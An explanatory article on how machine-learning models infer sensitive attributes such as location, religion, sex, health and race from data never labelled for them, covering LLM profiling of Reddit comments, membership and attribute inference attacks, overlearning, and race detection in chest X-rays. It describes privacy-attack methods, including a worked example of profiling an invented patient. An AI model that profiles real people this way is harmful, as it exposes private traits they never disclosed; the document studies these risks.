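# Sensitive attributes that models infer from data never labelled as sensitive

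## What does it mean to infer a sensitive attribute?

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person from data that does not state it. Machine-learning models can do this with text, speech, photographs and video, often as a by-product of training for another purpose on data in which nobody labelled that fact.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, a made-up Reddit comment. The writer complains about a bad intersection on the way to work and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 answered Melbourne, the city best known for hook turns, which are right turns that drivers start from the left-hand side of the road. To protect real users, the researchers published only made-up examples that stay close to comments in their Reddit data. On the real profiles,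 GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

Knowing someone's home city can help identify them. Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that a few facts such as location, sex and date of birth are enough to single out half of the US population. The kind of reasoning used to infer a home city can also reveal more private attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comment whose writer found a mall crowded "before Maghrib". Maghrib is the Islamic sunset prayer, so the writer is probably Muslim.

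Religion is a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact about a person that law or custom protects, like ethnicity, health, sexual orientation, sex or age. The mention of Maghrib is a proxy, an ordinary feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute. Makhlouf and colleagues infer from the same comment that the writer is male, because the writer stopped for karak (a spiced milk tea) and snacks, which they treat as a habit more common among men in the Gulf. This proxy is much weaker, and a model that relies on it will be wrong about a lot of women.

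Inferring an attribute also means going beyond what the text states. *InferPriv* (2026) tests AI assistants that draft replies for a user. A second model guesses the sender's attributes from the reply alone. If the reply asks for a lower-sodium meal, the guess has to name the reason for the request, such as high blood pressure, and not just repeat the request.

A model can learn to infer a sensitive attribute that nobody has labelled. A label is an answer that someone attaches to a training example, such as "spam" on an email, so that the model can learn to predict it. The training objective is the measure of error that the model is trained to reduce. A language model's main objective is to predict the next word, and the text already contains the right answers, so no one has to record which writers live in Melbourne.

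A model turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from that list. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model only to tell men from women in face photographs. They then trained a second, small model to predict race from the first model's representations, and it was right 62.18% of the time. The representations therefore contained information about race, which the first model was not trained to predict.

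### One patient, three kinds of exposure

Privacy researchers use overlapping names for events that expose different people. The example of an invented patient, Marta, helps distinguish these events. She has myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that tires the muscles, and has told no one at work.

Marta posts on a knitting forum under a nickname. Over a few months she mentions that her eyelids droop by dinner time and that her jaw tires halfway through a steak. A colleague who knows the nickname pastes the posts into a chatbot and asks what illness the writer might have. This is inference from an input. The chatbot's developer doesn't need to have seen anything Marta wrote, because her posts contain the clues and the model has general medical knowledge. Anyone who writes, speaks or appears on camera is exposed to it, and the attacker needs only the material and access to a model. Staab and colleagues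 emphasize that with an off-the-shelf model, the attacker no longer has to collect a large dataset and train a profiler.

Suppose that Marta's hospital trains a model on past admissions to predict how long patients will stay, and offers it online. Each training record holds age, postcode, diagnosis and length of stay. The colleague knows Marta's age and postcode, and that she was away for nine days last spring, but not her diagnosis. So the colleague enters her details with each possible diagnosis in turn and notes which one brings the prediction closest to nine days. This is inference about a training record. It exposes only the people whose records the hospital used, and it requires much more of the attacker, who must already have most of the record and might have done just as well by imputation, which means guessing the missing value from population patterns without using the model.

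Membership inference instead tries to determine whether a particular record was used to train a model. Say a university trains a model to predict hours of sleep from fitness-watch data, using 400 volunteers who all have myasthenia gravis. The data has no column for diagnosis, since everyone's would be the same. The colleague gets hold of Marta's watch log, a complete and harmless record, and tests whether it was in the training data. One common test uses the model's loss, the size of its error on the record. Models tend to err less on records they trained on, so the attacker guesses "member" when the loss falls below a threshold. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a version whose threshold is the average loss on training examples. If the guess is right, the colleague learns Marta's diagnosis. NIST uses a study of patients with a rare disease to explain why membership alone can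 be private. Had the university recruited volunteers from the general public, a correct guess would reveal only that Marta once joined a sleep study.

The term "attribute inference" is used for two different events. NIST's glossary uses *attribute inference attacks* only for inferring sensitive attributes of a training record from partial knowledge of that record, as in Marta's hospital example. Makhlouf and colleagues use the same term for prompting a model with somebody's text, as in her knitting forum example. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study of an AI system, refers to sensitive properties "not explicitly disclosed", which could mean either. Readers have to check which event the researchers tested, because the defences differ. If the hospital retrains its model without Marta's record, the length-of-stay attack can no longer target that record, but her forum posts reveal as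 much as before.

### Memorisation

None of these attacks requires the model to repeat anything it trained on, so they differ from memorisation, the verbatim reproduction of training text. Makhlouf and colleagues demonstrated memorisation by sending the open model GPT-J-6B an email header with empty From, To and Subject lines 5,000 times. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron emails, an archive of company mail in the model's training data. Counting only addresses found in the archive matters because a model completing "please send an email to" will nearly always produce something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists.

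A model can recall only what was in its training data, but it can infer an attribute from a comment posted after it was trained. The two can look alike in practice, because Reddit comments may well be in a language model's training data, and a model that names a commenter's city might be recalling the person's other posts. Staab and colleagues checked for this by giving models the beginning of each of 720 longer comments from their data and comparing the continuation with the real ending. The only close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. This makes recall an unlikely explanation for the models they tested, but they could not run the check on Anthropic's Claude models.

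Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a model as a data store when it reproduces training text and as an inference engine when it deduces someone's age or location. They also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered inference from an input and two other topics. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, make a similar distinction, treating membership inference and the extraction of training text as risks of training, and the profiling of people from their posts as a malicious use of a finished model.

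### How good is a guess?

Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, is the usual measure of all these attacks, but accuracy alone is not very informative. If 900 of a forum's 1,000 members share a religion, a program that guesses that religion for everyone scores 90% without reading any posts. It is also wrong about all 100 people in the minority, who may have the most to fear from exposure.

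A model that does read the posts might correctly classify 830 of the 900 people in the majority and 70 of the 100 in the minority, which again gives 90% accuracy. It labels 140 people as members of the minority and is right about half of them, whereas picking people at random from the forum would find a member one time in ten. This is a serious leak, even though the model is no more accurate than the one that doesn't read the posts and leaks nothing.

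So an accuracy figure needs a baseline, the accuracy of the best guess that someone could make without the input. One way to combine the two is to ask what share of the blind guesser's mistakes the model removes:

(accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

In Song and Shmatikov's experiment, always guessing the most common race would have scored 42.52%, so the model's 62.18% accuracy removes about a third of the mistakes. Staab and colleagues also had GPT-4 guess the sex of 1,900 Twitter users from a set balanced between women and men. It scored 90.2% against a baseline of 50%, which removes about four-fifths of the mistakes. Both forum programs also score 90%, but they remove none. The minority still has to be examined separately, because the formula gives zero even to the program that found 70 people.

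Researchers can sometimes measure the blind guess directly. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can profile speakers from their voices. It also gave the models empty audio, asked the same questions repeatedly and recorded the answers. Empty audio contains no information about a speaker, so a model's answer about the speaker's income reflects its prior assumptions.

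Studies also differ in what they count as a correct answer. Makhlouf and colleagues accept an age within five years of the truth. Staab and colleagues keep a separate category for answers that are correct but vague, such as "Ohio" for somebody from Cleveland. Many studies also report top-3 accuracy, which counts a case as a success if the truth is among the model's three best guesses. This is a fair measure when an attacker can check a shortlist by other means, but the baseline rises with the number of guesses. When marital status has four possible values, three different random guesses will include the right one 75% of the time.

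Researchers usually also report the area under the curve (AUC) for membership inference. The attack gives each record a score, with a higher score meaning the record is more likely to be a member. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC is attractive because its expected value does not depend on the share of members in the test.

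Makhlouf and colleagues needed that property when they tested a close relative of membership inference, which works out whether a document is in the database that a chatbot searches before it answers. In their standard set-up, 80% of the test documents were members, and when the signal was weak their classifier labelled nearly everything a member, which inflated F1, a common alternative to AUC. The same attack's AUC ranged from 0.577, barely better than chance, on one collection of trivia questions to 0.895 on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. But AUC averages over everybody, so an attack can score close to 0.5 and still classify a few people with near certainty.

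A model's accuracy also depends on whether we count the cases it declines to answer. Suppose a model answers only for the 40 forum members who mention their own place of worship, gets 38 of them right, and prints "unknown" for the other 960. Its accuracy is 95% over its answers but 3.8% over the whole forum. The share of cases in which a model declines to answer, here 96%, is its abstention rate.

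In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models everyday personal videos and asked them to infer the maker's occupation, among other things, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. They report 76.86% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini against 29.88% for human evaluators, and describe such models as superhuman. But GPT-4o-mini abstained 96.50% of the time, so the 76.86% can refer only to the remaining 3.50%, or roughly 3 right answers per 100 cases. The humans never abstained on occupation and got about 30. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max abstained on a quarter of the full videos and was right on 35.14% of the rest, which comes to about 27. (The paper's results table gives GPT-4o-mini different figures on single frames, 45.00% accuracy with 84.71% abstention, which would make about 7.) These results don't show that people are better at this than models. But to support the word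 "superhuman", the humans would have to be scored on just the cases that GPT-4o-mini answered, and nobody did this.

Wang and colleagues instead count a refusal as a wrong answer. Under that rule, the cautious forum model's score drops from 95% to 3.8% for the same replies. A low score can therefore result from either good safeguards or a poor ability to infer attributes from speech. GPT-4o-Audio scored 0.00% on speakers' weight because it refused every question, so its score doesn't show what it could have inferred from the voice.

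## Why do models learn attributes nobody labelled?

A model can learn an unlabelled attribute in three main ways. First, ordinary features such as purchases or word choices correlate with the attribute and act as proxies for it. Second, features the model needs for its own task may also happen to separate people by the attribute. Third, a model trained to predict huge amounts of text, sound or images makes fewer errors if it infers what sort of person produced them. All three can happen in one model, which makes it hard to tell how a particular guess came about.

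### Proxies and weak cues

The US retailer Target worked out which of its customers were pregnant from purchases of unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) recounts the case because none of these products looks like health data. Pregnant women buy them more often than other customers do, and that difference is enough to make the purchases a proxy for pregnancy.

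One such purchase is weak evidence, but several can add up to strong evidence. This is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the cue is among people with the attribute divided by how common it is among everyone else.

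Suppose that 10% of a forum's members belong to a religious minority, and that ten habits, such as a turn of phrase or a time of posting, are each 1.5 times as common in the minority as outside it. Suppose also that the habits are independent, so that within either group, having one habit makes no other habit more or less likely. A member with one habit has odds of 1.5 to 9, a 14% chance of belonging to the minority. With five habits the chance is 46%. With all ten, the odds are

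(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 ÷ 9 ≈ 6.4

which is a probability of about 86.5%, from ten cues that would each persuade nobody.

Few people have all ten habits, though. If each habit occurs in 30% of the minority and 20% of everyone else, lacking one multiplies the odds of belonging to the minority by 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875. A typical member of the minority has three of the ten habits, which gives a probability of 13%, barely above the starting point. With a hundred such habits, a typical member has thirty, and the probability rises to 65%. Weak proxies are mostly a problem when there are many of them, as there can be in a long posting history or years of purchases.

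Real cues also overlap. If all ten habits come from attending the same weekly class, anyone with one of them has the other nine, so the right answer stays at 14%. A program that multiplies all ten ratios will still report 86.5%. Most cases fall in between. Five pairs of duplicates, for example, count as five cues and give 46%. Logistic regression and neural networks avoid much of this double counting because they fit the weights of all the cues together and can give less weight to a cue that repeats another. Dependence can also make cues more informative together than separately. Neither eating late nor the date reveals much about a person's religion, but someone who eats late only during Ramadan is probably Muslim.

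The best-known test on real people used Facebook Likes, which users give to endorse a page, brand or statement. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Likes of 58,466 US volunteers, about 170 each. They reduced each user's Likes to 100 numbers, using only which Likes occur together and no personal facts. They then fitted a simple regression from those numbers to each attribute. The true values came from profiles and surveys, except for ethnicity, which they judged from profile pictures.

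The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African American from white users, 0.93 for women from men, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. It was only 0.60 for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

People often quote these AUCs as accuracies. Solove writes that the researchers correctly identified race 95% of the time, and the study's wording makes that mistake easy. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so it doesn't reflect the size of the groups. Only 4.3% of the men here were labelled gay. An AUC of 0.88 would fit a threshold that flagged 65% of the gay men and 10% of the straight men. Out of every 1,000 men, it would flag 28 who are gay and 96 who are not. That is still about five times better than picking men at random,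 and the men flagged by mistake may suffer as much as those flagged correctly.

The predictions relied very little on open declarations. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to use popular Likes that were only moderately indicative, such as "Britney Spears". "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the researchers could see no reason for it. They also tested how accuracy changed with the number of Likes, using 500 users with at least 300 each. Predictions from one random Like were better than guessing, and each further Like improved them less than the one before. Overlapping cues would produce that pattern, although any measure with an upper limit levels off eventually.

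Other records, including bodily measurements, can also serve as proxies for sensitive attributes. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and real income. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

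### Features that serve two purposes

Kosinski and colleagues chose which attributes to predict and supplied the labels. A neural network learns its own features from raw data, and some of them can encode an attribute that nobody was looking for.

A network trained to tell men from women in photographs might learn to measure the shape of the brow, or how much darker the lips are than the skin around them. Both measurements vary with ethnicity as well as sex, and the training objective does nothing to remove the variation with ethnicity. Song and Shmatikov called this effect overlearning, meaning that a model learns attributes that are not part of its objective. They knew of only one earlier mention of it, in another paper's acknowledgements.

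Song and Shmatikov could infer race from their gender classifier's representations 62% of the time, even though knowing race would have been almost no help in predicting sex. They measured the association between the two in the photographs with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, and got 0.035. The classifier is therefore unlikely to have learned race as a proxy for sex.

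They then trained the classifier again on faces of a single race, once each for white, Black, Asian and Indian faces. They ran these four models on faces of all four races and had a second model predict race from the representations. It was right between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, almost as often as before, so the representations still contained information about race even though each classifier had been trained on faces of only one.

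The effect also turned up with other kinds of data and other tasks:

| Network's own task | What the second model read from its representations | Majority guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Sex, from a face (another collection) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Writer's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 users | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Star rating, from a review | Which of 137 reviewers | 15.9% | 33.1% |
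| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

The second model always had labels for the sensitive attribute, so these figures show only that the representation still contained the information. They don't show that the network had learned it, since a photograph contains plenty of information about race before any network processes it. Song and Shmatikov also adapted each trained network to the sensitive attribute with a small amount of labelled data, and compared it with a new network trained on only that data. When the small dataset was 2% of the size of the original, the adapted network was 13 percentage points better at identifying who wrote a tweet and nearly 5 points better at identifying race. With more data, the advantage for race shrank to between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and on the medical records there was essentially none. Training on the harmless task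 therefore usually helped with the sensitive one, though how much varied a lot.

Song and Shmatikov compared a gender classifier, layer by layer, with a network trained to predict race. The lower layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges and shading, became very similar in the two networks very early in training. They also found that a gender classifier moved further from its random starting point when its training faces came from 500 people instead of 50, with the same number of pictures. They conjecture that varied data leads a network to learn general-purpose features, which are useful for many tasks besides the one it was trained on. If so, censoring a representation to remove one attribute would tend to harm the network's performance on the task it was trained for as well.

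### Prediction rewards a guess about the writer

A language model has a more direct incentive to infer such attributes. Suppose a text reads "I left my coat in the" and the next word is the name for the luggage space of a car. If half of all writers are British and half American, and 90% of the British write "boot" and the rest "trunk", while the Americans do the reverse, a model with no information about the writer does best to give each word a probability of 50%.

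Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real next word, which at 50% comes to 1 bit. If "colour" and "fortnight" earlier in the text have already settled that the writer is British, the model can give "boot" 90%, and its average penalty falls to 0.47 bits. If the earlier words make it only 90% sure of the nationality, the average penalty is 0.68 bits. Better guesses about the writer therefore mean a lower loss. In general,

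P(next word | text) = sum over types of writer of P(next word | text, type) × P(type | text)

A model doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly. But to match the sum's predictions, it has to hold something equivalent to the last term, a guess about the writer, in its internal state. The same is true of any attribute that affects which words people choose, such as age, religion, occupation or illness, and inferring the attribute improves the model's predictions more when it affects many words.

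Ordinary text also states some attributes outright, near clues to them. People who complain about hook turns may also name Melbourne, and patients who describe drooping eyelids often name their diagnosis. A model that predicts enough of this text learns the connections and can apply them to a writer who gives only the clue.

Some speech models learn by filling in a hidden stretch of a recording from the sound on either side. A speaker's pitch and accent stay much the same across the gap, so representing who is speaking helps the model fill it in.

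This argument concerns what training rewards and does not establish how much a given model has learned. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) provides some evidence from three image models tested on chest X-rays: RAD-DINO, trained further on X-rays without labels, and two versions of DINOv2, trained on everyday photographs. Models of this family learn partly by giving matching representations to different crops of the same picture, which favours features the crops share, and these would often include the patient's sex. Simple classifiers could predict sex from the X-ray representations with an AUC of 0.99. However, sex is fairly easy to see on a chest X-ray, and the DINOv2 models were not trained on patient images. Their result fits general-purpose features at least as well as it fits any incentive to model the person.

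### Race in medical images

Race is visible in many photographs of faces, so it isn't very mysterious that a face classifier retains it. It is much harder to explain how a model could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, because radiologists generally believe that they cannot. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that standard image models can do so easily. These models did have patients' self-reported race as labels, but nobody could identify the feature in the images that matched the labels.

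The main experiments used three US collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, with 53,073 patients, CheXpert, with 65,400, and one from Emory University's hospitals, with 90,518. For Black patients the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on collections the model had not trained on. For Asian patients the lowest AUC on a collection the model had not trained on was 0.91. The models also worked on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), X-rays of the neck (about 0.92) and mammograms (0.81).

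The researchers then tested the obvious suspects:

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone, without the image | 0.55 |
| Body size | Images, within each body-mass group | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | Disease labels alone, without the image | 0.57–0.61 |
| Disease | Images of patients with no finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Breast density | Density and age alone, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
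| Bone density | Images with the brightest pixels clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Several together | Age, sex, disease and body size, without the image | 0.65 |

One control, training a model on a dataset with equal disease distribution, did lower the AUC, to 0.75. Disease patterns might explain the drop, or the model might have had fewer images to learn from.

Degrading the images reduced the models' performance less than one would expect. At 160 × 160 pixels or more the AUC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. Models still performed well on images put through a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

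No single region accounted for the result either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Models trained on only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. The preprint describes most single squares as nearly as good as the whole image, which is generous for the middle row. The signal appears to be spread widely but stronger near the top of the chest.

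An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues conflicts with the findings of Gichoya and colleagues. It found an AUC of just 0.66 for race in a hospital dataset of 1,296 patients, using a model trained on the large public collections with only its final layers retrained. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that mismatched labels hurt the model's performance, but they had no access to the data to check.

### Scanners, settings and shades of grey

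Most of those tests check whether one factor can explain the result alone, and the weak-cue arithmetic is a reason to test combinations too. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, but their combined test, which scored 0.65, covers only information that hospitals had recorded.

How staff take and process an X-ray also affects the image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several members of the earlier team, reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. From these counts alone, their best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77. Gichoya and colleagues had tried thresholds on average pixel brightness and found no signal (0.50), so the full spread of greys evidently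 holds information that an average loses.

Grey levels depend on the patient's body, the scanner, and the voltage and exposure that a technician selects. Burns and colleagues therefore restricted the data to one model of scanner, one voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks given the full images still scored 0.99, so their performance can't depend on differences in those settings. Models given only grey counts improved when the researchers fixed the voltage, but got worse when the researchers fixed both voltage and exposure, which also left less data.

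### What this does to a diagnosis

A model trained to find disease in medical images may also learn to detect patients' race, even though nobody trained it to, and this could affect its diagnoses. Radiologists could not easily notice the problem, since they can't see race in the images themselves.

The most direct test of the first step is in the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues. They trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The network had overlearned in the same sense as the gender classifier.

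In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) later ran nearly the same experiment, with the same type of network and image collection, and got 0.64 instead of 0.86. On CheXpert they got 0.62. They had kept only one frontal X-ray per patient, randomly rotated and flipped the training images, and built a test set with equal numbers of positive cases for each disease and racial group. They regard most of these steps as good practice that reduces bias. If they are right, a fair part of the 0.86 came from how researchers chose and prepared the images, though nobody has tested the steps separately to find out which mattered.

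Sutariya and Petersen also tried preprocessing the images to remove information about race. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the race AUC further, to 0.57, but also lowered diagnostic performance on CheXpert from 0.74 to 0.70. Neither method made a clear difference on MIMIC-CXR. They call cropping an effective strategy, but a drop of 0.03 in one of two test sets is weak evidence for that.

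A model's representation can contain information about race without that information influencing the diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in single-disease models as in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little. Results were worse for a broader chest X-ray foundation model built from more than 800,000 images. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that Glocker's team found significant differences by sex and race in the features this model used to detect disease.

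The harm is usually underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy, so that the patient gets no treatment. Earlier work that Gichoya and colleagues cite found that X-ray models did this more often to Black and female patients than to white and male ones. According to MIT News (2024), MIT researchers found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. That fits the theory that models use race, sex or age as a diagnostic shortcut, but it is a correlation across models and could have other causes. When Glocker and colleagues accounted for differences in age, sex and disease between racial groups, much of the underdiagnosis gap tended to disappear.

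Sharma's study comes closer to directly testing whether models use age and sex. Removing information about both from a model's representations made its disease predictions worse in all 12 combinations of model and disease dataset. That alone is weak evidence of use, because ageing and a disease such as glaucoma can change an eye in similar ways, so removing age may also remove real signs of disease. Sharma therefore paired each sick patient with a healthy one of nearly the same age and, where numbers allowed, the same sex. Among such pairs, age and sex cannot help with the diagnosis. If the models had been relying on real signs of disease, removing the information should still have made their predictions worse, but the test could no longer detect a loss. On one glaucoma dataset, a loss of up to 0.09 in AUC vanished, although that dataset had only 79 pairs. The models had apparently been using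 age and sex as shortcuts. Sharma did not test race.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-ray models. The underdiagnosis gap between age groups narrowed, but they report no such improvement for race. For brain scans, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) refers to earlier work by the same group in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used both sex and race as shortcuts. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing maps of the image regions that matter for predicting the disease with maps for predicting sex or race.

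### Where the signal lies

Nobody has settled which features image models use to identify race, but anatomy is one possibility. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), researchers produced altered X-rays that raised or lowered a classifier's prediction and asked an expert panel what changed. As the prediction moved towards Black, the panel noticed that bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs, and the upper lungs looked smaller. The panel warned that differences in how doctors screen for and diagnose lung disease could confound the finding about the upper lungs.

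The position of the collarbones also depends on posture and the direction of the beam, so the other main possibility is that models detect how hospitals take the X-rays. The same work counts two standard views. In one, common for patients too ill to stand, the beam enters through the chest. The other, in which it enters through the back, made up 31.1% of the X-rays of Black patients and 24.1% of those of white patients. Seeing this second view therefore multiplies the odds that a patient is Black rather than white by about 1.3, which makes it a weak cue that adds up with others.

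Two more studies give some support to the explanation that models use how an image was taken. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, on MRI scans of the heart, found that classifiers for race relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy remained high after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped tightly around it. This is evidence against heart anatomy as the source, but fat is part of the body, so the result doesn't show that the scanner is responsible. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to compare groups of X-rays and describe the differences. They concluded that models separate racial groups through differences in image acquisition, not anatomy. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's top description was right 47% of the time, so its finding on race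 needs follow-up.

Gichoya and colleagues argue against the acquisition theory on the grounds that their models kept working in other hospitals, and that in two of their collections all patients were imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Their argument depends heavily on that presumption, because if X-rays of Black and white patients tend to be taken in different circumstances at many American hospitals, a model that learned the difference at one hospital would do well at the next. Burns and colleagues controlled for scanner, voltage and exposure, but not for posture or view. Separating anatomy from acquisition properly would require images of patients of different races, matched for health and X-rayed in the same position on the same equipment.

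There might be no single feature that reveals race. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category that combines how people see themselves with how others see them, and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. Living conditions, medical care, ancestry and hospital practice could each leave slight traces in an image, which a network combines. That would explain why each candidate feature has looked weak on its own, and why cropping, blurring or clipping the image has never removed the signal completely.

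## What can language models infer from ordinary text?

The hook-turn example comes from the 2023 study that started research on what language models can infer about a writer. Staab and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Each model read a profile's comments and made three guesses about each of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location.

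GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 2 did better than smaller ones, with the smallest getting 51% of its first guesses right and the largest 66%.

GPT-4 was most accurate on sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), followed by location (86.2%), age (78.3%) and occupation (71.6%). It was least accurate on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%, from only 40 cases). Some attributes are easier to guess by chance than others. GPT-4 chose from two options for sex and five for income, but had no list of options for location. A random guess would almost never name the right city, so the location result is arguably the most impressive.

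Two of the researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The researchers calculate that this was 240 times faster and, with human labour valued at $20 an hour, 100 times cheaper. The speed figure compares one person with eight copies of GPT-4 running at once, so a single copy was about 30 times faster. But an attacker can add copies much more easily than they can find skilled investigators.

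### Where the right answers came from

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers of the same posts. The researchers read the 520 people's profiles and recorded what they could infer, sometimes using a search engine. They could also see which subreddit (a forum on one topic or place) each comment came from, which the models could not. Nobody asked the 520 people whether the guesses were true, so if a young woman's comments led both the researchers and GPT-4 to guess that she was a middle-aged man, GPT-4's guess counted as correct.

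As a check, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the dataset twice. The two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly sure of, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222. This suggests that some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes came from doubtful labels. The agreed labels could still be wrong, since two readers can share a stereotype.

The test also covers only the facts that a human reader could work out. The main test used 1,066, or about a quarter, of the 4,160 possible facts (520 people times eight attributes). GPT-4 got roughly 911 right, or 22% of all possible facts, but its accuracy on the untested ones is unknown. The comments came from 381 subreddits chosen because people there were likely to mention personal details.

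Some labels required little inference. The researchers gave 311 of the 1,184 original labels the easiest rating, and their example of an easy case is a PhD student who mentions having a master's degree. In a test of five of the attributes, GPT-4 still got 69.2% right at the hardest level, but that was only nine out of 13.

Other researchers cannot reuse these unpublished profiles, and *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a lack of real-world data for testing this kind of inference. *SPARC* (2026), a study of speech transcripts, lists two substitutes. RedDust labels more than 300,000 Reddit users from statements they make about themselves, such as their age or job, so it leaves out anyone who makes no such statements. SynthPAI contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote for invented people. Its labels are certain, but one model writes the clues that another model reads, and those clues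 could be more stereotyped than those real people leave.

### Tests with labels from the writers

Some newer tests take their labels from the writers themselves. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 208 Reddit users who displayed their age or sex in a tag beside their username. They removed comments that gave the answer away directly, leaving 93,591, or about 450 per person. Among the users for whom every method tested gave an answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 94.8% of the labels using the same direct approach as Staab and colleagues. Khan, He and colleagues' own method, which also identifies the posts behind each guess, matched 85.3%.

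The scoring for age in these figures is lenient, because a guessed range counts as correct if it contains the true age. Even so, the figures show that Staab and colleagues' results for age and sex did not come only from how they made their labels, at least when a model has a long history to read.

Khan and colleagues' method typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time when it saw only those posts, and 7.5% of the time when it saw the same number of random ones. A few posts therefore contained much of the useful information, but the rest of the history must have helped too, because the method did much better with all of it.

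Models do much worse with less text. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey by the pollster YouGov. In a side experiment, the researchers asked three models to infer these people's attributes from individual posts. GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the attribute, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered.

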